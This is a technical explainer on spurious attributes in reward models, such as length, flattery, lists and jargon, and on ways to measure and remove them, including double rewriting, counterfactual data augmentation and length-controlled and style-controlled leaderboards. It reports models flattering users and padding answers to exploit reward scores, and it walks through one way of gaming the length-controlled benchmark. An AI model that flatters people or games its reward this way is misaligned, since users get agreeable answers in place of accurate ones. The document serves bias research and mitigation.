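# Removing known spurious attributes from reward models by explicit bias modeling

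## Why reward models learn to reward length, flattery and formatting

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. Developers use reward models to train chat assistants because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, and paying people to grade every output during training would cost too much. Instead, a developer collects a limited number of human judgements, fits a reward model to them, and uses it to grade the other outputs. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though in some versions another AI model supplies the judgements.

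Reward models have a well-documented tendency to score a response higher because it is long, agrees with the user or uses a list, even when a shorter, franker or plainer response would be at least as good. These properties are spurious attributes, meaning that they raise the score without making the response better when everything else is held fixed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) gives an example with two responses to a question about the health benefits of exercise. One says that research has found several benefits. The flattering version opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and adds no information. Explicit bias modeling is a family of methods for identifying such an attribute in advance, estimating its contribution to the score, and removing that contribution.

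### From preference pairs to scores

The training data consist of preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one the rater preferred. The reward model usually starts as a language model. *ODIN* (2024), a paper on length bias, describes a setup in which the developer adds a final layer that turns the network's internal representation of the whole text into a single score.

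The labels are comparisons and the output is a score, so something has to connect the two. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the probability of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label:

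loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that σ(0.8), or 69%, of raters will choose A. The loss is 0.37 if a rater chooses A and 1.17 if the rater chooses B. Each A label widens the difference with a gradient of size 0.31, and each B label narrows it with a gradient of size 0.69. These updates cancel on average when raters choose A 69% of the time, so the difference stays at about 0.8.

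The loss depends only on differences between the rewards for responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to all of those rewards would not change it. The loss also has no term for quality, so the model can lower it by using any property of the text that helps predict the rater's choice.

### Optimising a policy against the scores

The policy is the language model that a developer trains or steers with these scores. The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N, which means sampling N responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. This doesn't change the policy's weights, and a larger N means stronger selection.

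Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so that high-scoring responses become more likely in the first place. Left alone, it can drive the policy towards text unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where the scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved from the starting model's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. In the exact solution to this problem, each response's probability is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. If one response scores 0.5 higher than another, its relative odds rise by a factor of 2.7 when β is 0.5, and by a factor of about 148 when β is 0.1.

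A small fault in the reward can therefore become a large one in the policy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that both best-of-N and KL-penalised training make an attribute more common if the highest-scoring responses show it more often than the starting model's responses do in general. Under light optimisation, the attribute becomes more common if responses with it have a higher average reward than responses without it. Under heavy optimisation, the highest scores matter most, so a few very highly rated flattering answers can make flattery more common even if flattering answers score lower on average.

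They also tested the prediction on prompts in which a user states a false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N picked agreeing responses more often on those prompts and less often on the rest.

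### How an attribute gets into the score

The most direct cause is that raters like these attributes. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a comparison of human and AI judges on multilingual data, found that both slightly preferred longer answers, humans a little more than AI judges, though the preference weakened once the length difference exceeded 100 words. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the clinical answers that won comparisons were systematically longer, without a matching advantage on the qualities that affect patient safety. On flattery, Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work on human preference data in which responses that matched the user's beliefs won more often, even after controlling for truthfulness.

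Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from a collection that developers have used to train many open reward models. When only one response used list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. These counts don't show why annotators made those choices. They may like lists, or the writers who made lists may also have had more to say.

In the second, indirect route, the attribute accompanies quality in the data, and the reward model learns to reward the attribute. *JudgmentBench* (2026) contains an extreme case, with outputs built to differ in quality and the longer output being the better one in 99.3% of pairs. Human raters picked the better output only 66.9% of the time, so always choosing the longer one would have been much more accurate.

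When useful content and length rise together, preference labels don't let a reward model tell them apart. If each useful point in an answer takes about 50 words, a reward that gives 0.5 per point and one that gives 0.5 per 50 words will predict nearly the same labels. Their predictions differ only when a policy starts adding words that make no useful point, which optimisation against the second reward encourages. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that preference data leave the reward underdetermined in this way whatever the sample size.

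### Why more labels do not remove a shared bias

Whether enough raters would close even the direct route depends on what kind of bias they have.

Suppose every rater judges by quality plus the same small bonus for length, 0.12 for each extra 100 words. If two answers are equally good but one is 100 words longer, raters will choose the longer one with probability σ(0.12), or 53%. If we estimate the bonus from 100 labels on such pairs, the standard error is about 0.20, too large to distinguish the bonus from zero. The error falls to 0.02 with 10,000 labels and 0.002 with a million. More labels bring the estimate closer to 0.12, and nothing in the procedure moves it towards zero.

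If raters' choices reflect a bonus for length, flattery or formatting, the maximum-likelihood estimator is supposed to learn it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that when the true reward is linear and choices follow a Bradley-Terry-type model, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the true reward. The "true" reward here is the one that generated the choices, so it includes the bonus.

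*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that each annotator compares the two responses with a personal bias, and that the labels are random because different annotators are drawn. Averaging is good at removing individual biases that scatter around zero, but it does not remove a bias that all annotators share.

A bias can affect the pooled preference even if only some annotators have it. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that annotators working under strain drift towards emotionally validating answers. They have no data showing that this happens, but their arithmetic holds for any shared bias. If a fifth of the labels come from raters whose preference has shifted by 15 percentage points, the pooled preference shifts by 3 points, from 0.50 to 0.53, which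 is again a reward difference of 0.12. Correlation among raters does not change this shift, but it makes the estimate noisier. In their example, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent ones.

At the theoretical optimum with β at 0.04, a reward gap of 0.12 multiplies the relative odds of the favoured response by about 20. Real training runs stop well short of that optimum, so the factor of 20 is an upper-end illustration.

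Shapira and colleagues find that the bias persists even if they assume infinite data and a reward model of unlimited capacity. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the raters' log-odds of preferring the agreeing response, averaged over pairs of an agreeing and a correcting response, are positive. A preference for agreement in most pairs is not enough, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many weak preferences for agreement. Real data are messier than either calculation assumes, so the standard errors above are best cases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes inference that stays valid with dependent labels and a wrongly specified model as largely an open problem.

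### The early evidence on length, and what remains

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) made length the field's main worry with a finding in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained reward models and policies on three datasets, starting from language models with 7 billion parameters. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack derives its labels from upvotes on technical question-and-answer sites, and RLCD uses synthetic preferences. They correlated length with reward across eight responses to each prompt and averaged the correlations over prompts. They then trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

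| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of length and reward, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain left among responses of similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The first two rows are the striking ones. The labels lean towards length only mildly, while the learned scores follow it closely. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the models learn. On most training pairs the reward model never became confident either way, and where it did become confident, rightly or wrongly, it tended to back the longer response. Length was an easy pattern in data that offered few others. (Balancing the lengths in the training pairs did not reliably cure it.)

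They also replaced the reward model with a score that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. Policies trained on that score beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained on the real reward models. The judges were also language models and may have favoured length, so these win rates may reflect length bias in the evaluations of the time as much as in the rewards.

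Later reward models also overgeneralize from their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested responses rewritten to exaggerate one attribute (length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness). On average across the five attributes, people slightly disliked the exaggerated attribute (a correlation of −0.12 with their preferences), while a strong reward model favored it (+0.36).

As of 2026 the problem persists, though some reward models now penalise length instead of rewarding it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public leaderboard, and found length effects in all five. The older model rewarded verbosity. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalised it, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. All five gave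 lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, and their scores changed with the position of the correct option in a list. On questions that a model could otherwise score correctly, it favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. The scores also correlated, weakly on average, with how closely a response resembled the style of particular language models.

### Why length is the standard case, and where a correction can act

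Most methods for removing a known attribute were first built for length, partly because tokens are easy to count exactly in any response. A simple rule can detect a list. Flattery is much harder to detect because agreement is often implicit. Shapira and colleagues warn that a detector will confuse neutrality with soft endorsement, and that a policy trained against the detector may exploit its errors.

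Length bias is also hard to remove because length is partly informative about quality, since a longer answer may contain more useful content. *JudgmentBench* tried to separate the two by having 12 returning annotators compare its excellent outputs with new, longer versions of the weaker ones. It still could not isolate length bias, because the longer versions might have contained more useful analysis and the rewriting might have changed their quality. Removing everything correlated with length also removes some of the reward for substance, but removing too little still rewards the policy for padding its answers.

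Developers can correct a reward model's scores, the model itself or its training data. To correct the scores, the developer subtracts an estimate of what the attribute contributed, in the simplest case a fixed amount per token. This requires no access to the model's weights, but the developer must measure the attribute for every response. Other corrections change the model. *ODIN* trains one output to capture length and another to be uncorrelated with it, then discards the length output before reinforcement learning. Fein and colleagues delete a direction from the internal representation of a model that someone else has already trained. The remaining corrections change the data, for instance by adding pairs in which the padded or flattering version is labeled as the worse response, and the developer then has to train the reward model on them.

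## Choosing an attribute and measuring how much the reward depends on it

To remove the effect of length or flattery from a reward, a developer first needs to measure the attribute as a number in every response, then estimate how much the reward changes with that number. The amount it changes is the reward model's reliance on the attribute. Reliance is always measured on a fixed set of responses, the audit data, and Lamparth and colleagues stress that the same reward model can show a different reliance on another set.

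### Defining the attribute

Some attributes can be measured with a line of code. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters, and overlap with the prompt as the number of tokens that the prompt and response share divided by the number in the response. Other attributes, such as jargon and vagueness, need a judge. Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to label responses for jargon, vagueness and list formatting, so GPT-4o's mistakes become errors in the attribute labels. *BiasReducer* (2026) gives each attribute a measurable text signal and, for most of them, adds rewrites that raise or lower the attribute. A developer can use these rewrites to check that the signal changes when the attribute does.

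Some attributes don't apply to every response. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that neutral questions have no clear sentiment to change. When GPT-4o had to rewrite a question about folding clothes in a negative tone, it produced a question about folding them so that they are "annoyingly the same size". The researchers therefore used only datasets in which the attribute made sense throughout.

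A count of a feature such as bullet points partly measures length, because a three-word answer has no room for ten of them. A developer can still treat lists as a separate attribute by using a yes-or-no label for whether the answer contains one, since length doesn't limit that label the way it limits a count.

### Deciding whether the attribute is spurious

Lamparth and colleagues' test for a spurious attribute compares responses to the same prompt that match on every other attribute on the developer's list. If the average true quality of these responses is the same whatever the attribute's value, the attribute is spurious on the audit data. Otherwise it is relevant to quality.

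Whether an attribute counts as spurious depends on which other attributes are on the list. If the list includes the number of correct points in an answer, length may turn out to be spurious, because two answers that make the same points can be equally good at 100 words and at 200. Without that entry, length becomes relevant, since longer answers tend to make more points.

The test classes a partly informative attribute such as length as relevant. This is the cautious choice, but the test doesn't measure how much of the attribute to keep, and developers can't determine that from preference data either. In practice they decide for themselves, and a developer who sets out to remove an attribute has already judged it to be spurious.

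The right decision can also depend on the prompt. A numbered list suits a request for five book titles better than a request for a condolence letter. When Bharadwaj and colleagues labelled lists, they also recorded whether the prompt had explicitly or implicitly asked for a list.

The association between length and human ratings also varies. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared responses while controlling for the prompt, the model that produced them and their position on the page. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. That difference grew by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length, and by 1.68 points in conversations about controversial topics. These associations don't show whether the extra words were useful, but they suggest that a fixed adjustment per word will be wrong for many prompts.

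### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

The quickest way to measure reliance is to score all the audit responses and correlate the scores with the attribute. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), an early paper on length bias, reported correlations of 0.18 to 0.39 between length and reward for three reward models on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences.

A pooled correlation mixes differences among the answers to one prompt with differences between prompts. The differences between prompts can mislead because, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) note in *Poolwise*, Bradley-Terry training does not determine how high the answers to one prompt score relative to the answers to another.

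Here is a small invented case:

| Prompt | Words | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Name a capital city | 40 | 1.1 |
| Name a capital city | 60 | 0.9 |
| Write an essay | 400 | 3.1 |
| Write an essay | 600 | 2.9 |

The shorter answer gets the higher reward on both prompts, yet the pooled correlation between length and reward is 0.93. A developer who relied on that correlation would penalise length in a reward model that already favours shorter answers.

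Best-of-N and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty choose among answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts don't affect the result. To remove these differences, we subtract each prompt's average from the scores and from the attribute, then correlate what is left. This gives the within-prompt correlation. The per-prompt averages that Singhal and colleagues reported serve the same purpose. Lamparth and colleagues recommend looking at both the pooled and the within-prompt correlation, because reliance that shows up only in the pooled one comes from differences between prompts, and the policy can't exploit it.

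The two can differ considerably in real data. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, correlated response length with a sycophancy score given by AI judges. The correlation was 0.18 across 1,200 responses, but 0.55 in the category of prompts where users appeal to authority. It was −0.16 in the category where users seek praise, because the most flattering answers there were short and effusive. The audit compared categories of prompts rather than single prompts, and used judges' scores rather than rewards, but averaging hides the same kind of difference.

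*PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, reports a pooled correlation of 0.31 between length and reward over 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The reward model picked the longest answer on 30.8% of prompts, more than the 20% expected from a model that ignored length and everything related to it. The paper takes the 30.8% figure as a sign that length was not the dominant factor, which seems fair.

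Differences between prompts do matter for one common use of reward models, which is choosing the best responses from a large pool to use as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average score of separate reference answers to the same prompt, and then kept the top 30% of the pool. The subtraction didn't change the rankings within prompts, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six open reward models they tested, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Someone who filters data this way should therefore keep the information about differences between prompts.

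### Why the regression slope is larger than the effect of length

Comparing answers to the same prompt still doesn't separate length from the quality that comes with it. Suppose that, among the answers to one prompt, quality q and length L both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the correlation between them is 0.5. The reward model has learned

r = q + 0.8L

The developer can see r and L but not q, and so regresses reward on length. The slope is

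Cov(r, L) / Var(L) = Cov(q, L) + 0.8 = 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3

Padding a single answer until it is one standard deviation longer, without changing its quality, raises its reward by 0.8.

The gap of 0.5 reflects quality. An answer that is one standard deviation longer than average is also, on average, half a standard deviation better, and the reward model should reward that. The regression picks up this difference because it compares different answers, whereas the padding test compares two versions of the same answer. If the developer subtracted 1.3 for each unit of length, the corrected reward would also lose some of its link to quality.

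Even a perfect reward model, r = q, would have a slope of 0.5 on these answers. A positive correlation is therefore not enough to show that a reward model is biased. A correlation near zero isn't enough to clear it either, as we can see by changing the audit data and leaving the reward model alone:

| Correlation of quality and length in the audit data | Regression slope | Effect of padding |
|---|---|---|
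| −0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Adding q to the regression would recover 0.8, but if developers could measure quality directly, they would not need a reward model. They can instead build counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a response that differ, as far as possible, in only one attribute. Keeping everything else the same is difficult. If the person or model padding a response also adds a useful fact worth 0.3, the reward rises by 1.1 instead of 0.8, and the developer again counts some quality as bias.

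### Rewriting a response twice

Writing thousands of counterfactual pairs by hand is expensive, so researchers usually have a language model rewrite existing responses. The model tends to change more than it was told to. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, whichever attribute it is told to change. If the reward model penalizes typos, the difference in reward between the original and the rewrite will combine the effect of the attribute with the effect of fixing typos.

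Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting twice. For a response that has the attribute, the procedure is:

1. Have a language model remove the attribute and change nothing else.
2. Have it put the attribute back into the rewritten text.
3. Score the two rewrites and subtract the first score from the second.

For a response without the attribute, the model first adds it and then removes it. The estimated effect is the average difference in score between the two rewrites of each response, and it does not use the original response's score.

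To see why this helps, write the reward as a(W) + b(e), where W is 1 if the attribute is present and 0 if it is absent, and e stands for everything that rewriting disturbs. For a response that starts with the attribute:

original − first rewrite = a(1) − a(0) + b(e original) − b(e first)

second rewrite − first rewrite = a(1) − a(0) + b(e second) − b(e first)

In the first line, the last two terms compare untouched text with tidied text. In the second line, both texts have been through the rewriting model, so those terms cancel on average.

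The researchers tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, an attribute that should have no effect on the reward. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews scored −7.6. When GPT-4o changed the opening word, it also fixed the spelling without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. It then restored the original opening, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites suggests that it has no effect. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from simple comparison and single rewrites became increasingly negative, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

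The unwanted changes cancel only if the rewriting model makes the same kinds of change in both directions and their effect on the reward doesn't depend on the attribute. If clean spelling adds more to the score of a long answer than to that of a short one, double rewriting estimates the effect of length among rewritten texts, which may differ from its effect in the originals.

The first assumption is more worrying, and an example in the appendix of *RATE* shows how it can fail. GPT-4o was asked to make a positive text about a criminal justice degree negative, and it changed what the degree "is able to" do into what it is "unable to" do. The second rewrite reversed this. The original scored 0.107, the first rewrite 0.039 and the second 0.109. The difference of 0.070 between the rewrites reflects a change in meaning as well as in tone, and the effect of the change in meaning can't cancel because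 only the first rewrite contains that change.

The same error can easily occur with length, because the easiest way to change a text's length is to add or remove information. A developer can check for such errors by repeating the typo experiment with other attributes. If the estimate changes when the audit data contain more of an unrelated attribute, the errors are not cancelling out.

Reber and colleagues tested several reward models that ranked highly on a public leaderboard and found that simple comparisons gave much larger effects of length than double rewriting did. They suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of the simpler method. This would fit the worked example, where quality accounted for 0.5 of the slope of 1.3, but it depends on how well GPT-4o held quality fixed. Clumsy padding in the longer versions could have made the estimated effect too small, if it lowered the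 reward. Useful additions can't explain the small estimate, because they would have made it too large.

The developers of another reward model tried to reduce several biases found in an earlier one, including length bias. The improvement on length was smaller when measured by double rewriting than by simple comparison, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

### Five attributes, measured against people

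Bharadwaj and colleagues applied double rewriting to five attributes: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). GPT-4o answered 100 questions for each attribute, rewrote each answer to exaggerate the attribute, and then rewrote that version to reduce it. The two rewrites form the pair. For length, structure and jargon, the questions came from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. For flattery, they generated questions that included a user's opinion, so that there was something to flatter. For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, where a good answer has to be specific.

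Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote set the human preference. For vagueness, the judges were three of the paper's authors, because the questions required expertise. Four open reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, also scored the pairs. For each attribute, the paper reports skew, the share of pairs in which the model prefers the exaggerated version, and miscalibration, the share in which the model and the human majority disagree.

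The reward models chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. The models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the rates were 47.5% for the models and 20.9% for people. Detecting the jargon bias requires the comparison with people, because the models preferred jargon in fewer than half of the pairs. On vagueness, the models had a skew of about 61% and disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs.

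Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the attributes, but it is harder to interpret than skew. The reward models preferred flattery slightly less often than people did, yet they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of the flattery pairs because they preferred it in different pairs. For jargon, a model that picked the exaggerated version at random 47.5% of the time would disagree with people on about 49% of pairs. The reward models disagreed on more than 50%, so their choices were almost useless for predicting which jargon people would accept.

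Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three commercial language models as judges. The models chose the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

Comparing reward models with human choices is useful, but as the previous section described, it will not reveal a bias toward flattery if people and the models share it. The pairs also have faults. In the paper's example for length, the short answer says that exercise is good for the heart, muscles and stress. The long one adds jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol, so it contains more information and more jargon. In an example for vagueness, the vague answer is also divided under headings, and these reward models favor structure. The printed instruction for removing structure repeats the one for removing flattery word for word. This may be a mistake in the appendix, but if GPT-4o received that instruction,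 the structure pairs did not measure what they were meant to.

### From training data to a repair

To find out where the preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the rewritten pairs with the 2,500 training pairs described in the previous section. In the most instructive case, jargon, annotators of the training pairs chose the response with jargon slightly more often than the one without, but people chose it only 20.9% of the time in the rewritten pairs. The questions differed, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but we would expect them if jargon tends to accompany good answers and people dislike it when the rest of the answer is held fixed. A reward model could easily learn from the training pairs to score responses with jargon higher.

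The link between the attribute and human choices was about the same in both sets for length, flattery and vagueness. The training labels alone therefore don't explain the reward models' stronger preferences, and the paper suggests that training amplifies slight patterns in the data. The evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained the models on data with different amounts of each attribute.

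The repair, known as counterfactual data augmentation, adds new training pairs. The researchers took pairs in which neither response had the attribute and had GPT-4o write it into the rejected response. The chosen response stayed the same, so the attribute appeared only in the rejected one. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each attribute. For the structure and jargon attributes, they also added a few hundred ordinary examples.

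The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The results for single attributes are less even. The table gives changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Attribute | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
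|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Skew fell for every attribute, but the improvement in agreement with people was clearly distinguishable from zero only for jargon and vagueness. The study had about 100 pairs per attribute, too few to detect small changes.

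Agreement with people seems to have fallen slightly for structure and flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the reward models had not originally preferred either attribute more often than people did. The new pairs train a model to reject an attribute whether or not the model overvalued it. They later trained the models on length, jargon and vagueness together, the three attributes that the first measurement had found to be preferred too often. Skew fell to 45.2% for length, about 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness, while the RewardBench score dropped by about 0.9%.

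## Subtracting the attribute from finished scores by regression

A developer who can't retrain a reward model can still correct its scores. The usual method is to fit a regression that predicts the score from the attribute, then remove the attribute's contribution to the prediction. Researchers developed the best-known correction of this kind for an automatic judge, but a reward model can favour long answers in the same way, and the judge's correction is easier to follow.

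### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions for chat assistants. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, then gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the tested model's win rate. Because the judge favours long answers, a developer could raise a model's win rate just by telling the model to write more.

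Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. To estimate this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(tested model wins) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

model term = θ(tested) − θ(baseline)

length term = φ × tanh(difference in length / s)

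instruction term = (ψ(tested) − ψ(baseline)) × γ(instruction)

Each θ is a model's general strength. In the length term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ sets how strongly length affects the judge's assessment of this model. The instruction term accounts for differences in how hard the instructions are for the baseline.

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends, so each further increase in length adds less. It equals 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, 0.96 for two and 0.995 for three. It is zero when the lengths are equal, and its sign flips when the two answers trade places. As a result, the baseline still scores exactly 50% against itself, and the win rates of two models against each other still add up to 100%.

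To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, keep the other terms as fitted, and average the resulting probabilities over the instructions. Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 1, the tested answer is one standard deviation longer, and we leave out the instruction term. The judge's predicted preference is σ(−0.4 + 0.76), or 0.59. Without the length term it is σ(−0.4), or 0.40, so the model looked better than the baseline only because its answer was longer.

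The regression can separate a model's strength from the effect of length only if the length difference varies between instructions. If a model's answers were always longer than the baseline's by the same amount, the length term would be constant, and the regression could not distinguish it from the model term.

In 2024 the correction made the benchmark much harder to game through the prompt. Dubois and colleagues told several models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and compared the win rates (in %) with those under the standard prompt:

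| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: standard | Raw: verbose | Controlled: concise | Controlled: standard | Controlled: verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

The effect of the prompt almost vanished for Mixtral. Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points when prompted to be verbose instead of concise. We can't tell from the table whether this is because its detailed answers really were better or because the regression missed part of the judge's bias.

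The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. A bootstrap test of the increase gave a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence is only suggestive. Arena voters may themselves prefer longer answers, and Dubois and colleagues call the site only a "silver standard". On the leaderboard itself, models with short answers gained the most. A GPT-4 version from June 2023 climbed 20 places, while open models trained with RLHF lost the most.

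A correction like this creates a new way to cheat. Someone can take a set of GPT-4 answers, keep the ones that clearly beat the baseline at about the same length, and cut the rest to a few characters. The short answers then lose and the answers of normal length win, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do well if its answers were longer. When Dubois and colleagues tried this, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They responded by adding a weak penalty on the size of φ, which makes the regression attribute losses to the model term first and to length only where the model term can't explain them. The manipulated model's length-controlled win rate fell to 12.2%, still more than three times its raw win rate, and the scores of unmanipulated models hardly changed.

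They also tried a simpler correction, which averages the win rate separately over answers longer than the baseline's and shorter ones. It did much worse under the same attack, which raised the score by 40.8 points, because one of the two groups can consist of just a few answers.

AlpacaEval is now out of date as a ranking of the strongest models. Its baseline dates from November 2023, and in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to a length-controlled win rate of 70% against it. The metric is more useful in research like theirs, for checking that a change to the reward improved a small policy's answers and didn't just lengthen them. But it corrects only for the judge's length bias, and *Style Outweighs Substance* found that the preferences of language-model judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

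### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena see two anonymous answers to their own prompt and vote for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with a Bradley-Terry regression, in which each model has a single strength coefficient. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site in 2024, suspected that long and heavily formatted answers were winning votes on style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction that adds four style covariates to the regression:

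P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The β are the models' strengths, and the z are the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. The regression estimates the β and γ together. The site then ranks models by β alone, which means ranking them by which would win if the answers matched in style.

LMSYS divides each difference by the total for the two answers, (A − B) / (A + B), and then normalises the result. The same difference in length therefore counts for less between long answers than between short ones. Before normalising, a gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. AlpacaEval's length term, by contrast, depends only on the difference in length.

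LMSYS fitted the regression with different sets of covariates and got these coefficients:

| Covariates included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Between two equally strong models, one unit of normalised length raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, and the formatting features add very little. If we leave length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists more than triples, because answers with lists tend to be long and the coefficient then includes some of the effect of length. In general, when a regression corrects for only one attribute, its coefficient can be expected to include the effects of correlated attributes that were left out.

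The choice of covariates also changes the ranking. Correcting for all four covariates moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th, GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Correcting only for length would have put Claude 3 Opus 14th, and correcting only for formatting would have put it 8th.

All models share one γ for each style feature, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate φ for each model. Sharing should make it harder for one developer to distort the correction by submitting odd answers, because those answers would be a small part of the data. The drawback is that it assumes voters react to length in the same way whichever model wrote the answer.

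The site, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, still works this way. Arena's *FAQ* describes a Bradley-Terry model with additional features for style control, and the company has published the code. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* went beyond layout by adding covariates for the number of emojis and for five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company added two more covariates in May 2026, when it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons partway through. One accounts for a bias towards the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage for models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns.

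Style effects can differ from one kind of task to another. In August 2025 Arena noticed that they were different for search than for ordinary chat, and it returned the search leaderboard to the plain Bradley-Terry model while it studied them. A length correction estimated on chat data could likewise be wrong for another kind of task.

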